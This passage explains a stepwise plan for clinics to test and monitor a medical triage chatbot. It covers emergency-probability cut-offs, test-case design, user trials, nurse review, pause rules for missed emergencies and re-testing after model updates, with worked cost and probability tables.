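The clinics first set the limits of the service. They might restrict it to adults who write in English or Spanish and exclude pregnancy. Then they have to decide how to weigh missed emergencies against needless visits. Yamin and colleagues stress that no single answer is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. If the clinics don't decide, they get the model's default trade-off, which varied considerably between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

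Stating the priority in the instructions usually helps, but not always enough. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed the stated priorities closely. Claude models moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed, and GPT-5-mini barely changed its behavior when its reasoning was set to the minimum. Yamin and colleagues therefore also suggest asking the model for the probability of an emergency and applying a cut-off outside the model. The clinics can choose the cut-off using cases their own doctors have reviewed.

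Suppose that the clinics consider a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless visit, and that their doctors review 200 cases, 40 of them emergencies:

| Cut-off | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 54 |
| 40% | 8 | 10 | 90 |

If the model's probabilities were accurate, the best cut-off would be about 9%. Here 20% does slightly better, possibly because the model tends to overestimate the danger. Yamin and colleagues found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a cut-off chosen from theory alone could work badly. But with only 40 emergencies, the difference between costs of 54 and 60 could easily be due to chance, so cautious clinics might choose 9% until they have reviewed more cases.

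For the second step, the clinics should use new cases from their own records and let the chatbot answer as it would answer a patient, since making it choose from multiple-choice options can change the result. To show that it misses fewer than about 1% of emergencies, they need to test it on several hundred of them. Each case should come in several wordings, with the misspellings and gaps of real messages. Some versions should also change a detail that matters, to check that the advice changes with it. For example, the advice should be more urgent if a headache came on suddenly instead of over several days.

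The answer key is partly a matter of judgment even when experienced doctors write it. In the cases used to test ChatGPT Health, doctors were unsure whether 384 of the 960 variants needed an emergency department or a doctor's visit within a day or two. The original study left these out of its main analysis. The clinics will see such patients, so they have to decide in advance which answers they will accept.

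In the third step, volunteers act out scenarios, some using the chatbot and others using whatever they normally would. The clinics measure what people decide to do rather than what the chatbot wrote. With about 390 people in each group, the clinics would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 54%. Staff should also read a sample of the conversations, including some where the person chose correctly, to check whether the chatbot asked about missing symptoms or just assumed an answer.

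If the results are good, the fourth step is to open the service at one site. At first a nurse checks each piece of advice before the patient sees it. This protects patients but can hide problems, because the nurse may come to trust the chatbot and stop looking closely. The clinics can add a few test cases with known errors to see how many the nurse catches. They can also offer the chatbot to a random half of the patients and compare the two groups' later hospital admissions.

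Once the nurse no longer checks every answer, the clinics have to find mistakes through monitoring. They can phone a random sample of patients who were told to stay at home, and look for others in hospital records. Before the first bad case occurs, they should also write a rule for when to pause the service. Suppose they will tolerate one missed emergency per 1,000 conversations. The table shows how likely each of two possible rules is to trigger a pause within the first 1,000 conversations.

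| Rule | True rate is 1 in 1,000 (tolerable) | True rate is 3 in 1,000 (too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at the second missed emergency | 26% | 80% |
| Pause at the fourth missed emergency | 2% | 35% |

The stricter rule would often pause an acceptable service, while the looser one would usually fail to stop a service with three times the tolerable rate. Which mistake is worse depends on what patients would do during a pause. If a nurse can answer the phone instead, the clinics can use the stricter rule.

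The sixth step applies whenever the vendor changes the model or the clinics change its instructions. The clinics can run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 private cases and have doctors review every case in which the advice differs. If that happens in 60 cases, the review takes a few hours. An update that fixes 40 errors and introduces 20 may still be unacceptable if the new ones are missed heart attacks. A change in how the chatbot talks to patients, such as asking fewer questions, calls for another test with users, because written cases wouldn't show the effect. The nurse should also go back to checking each answer for a while, since the earlier monitoring data describe a system the clinics no longer use.
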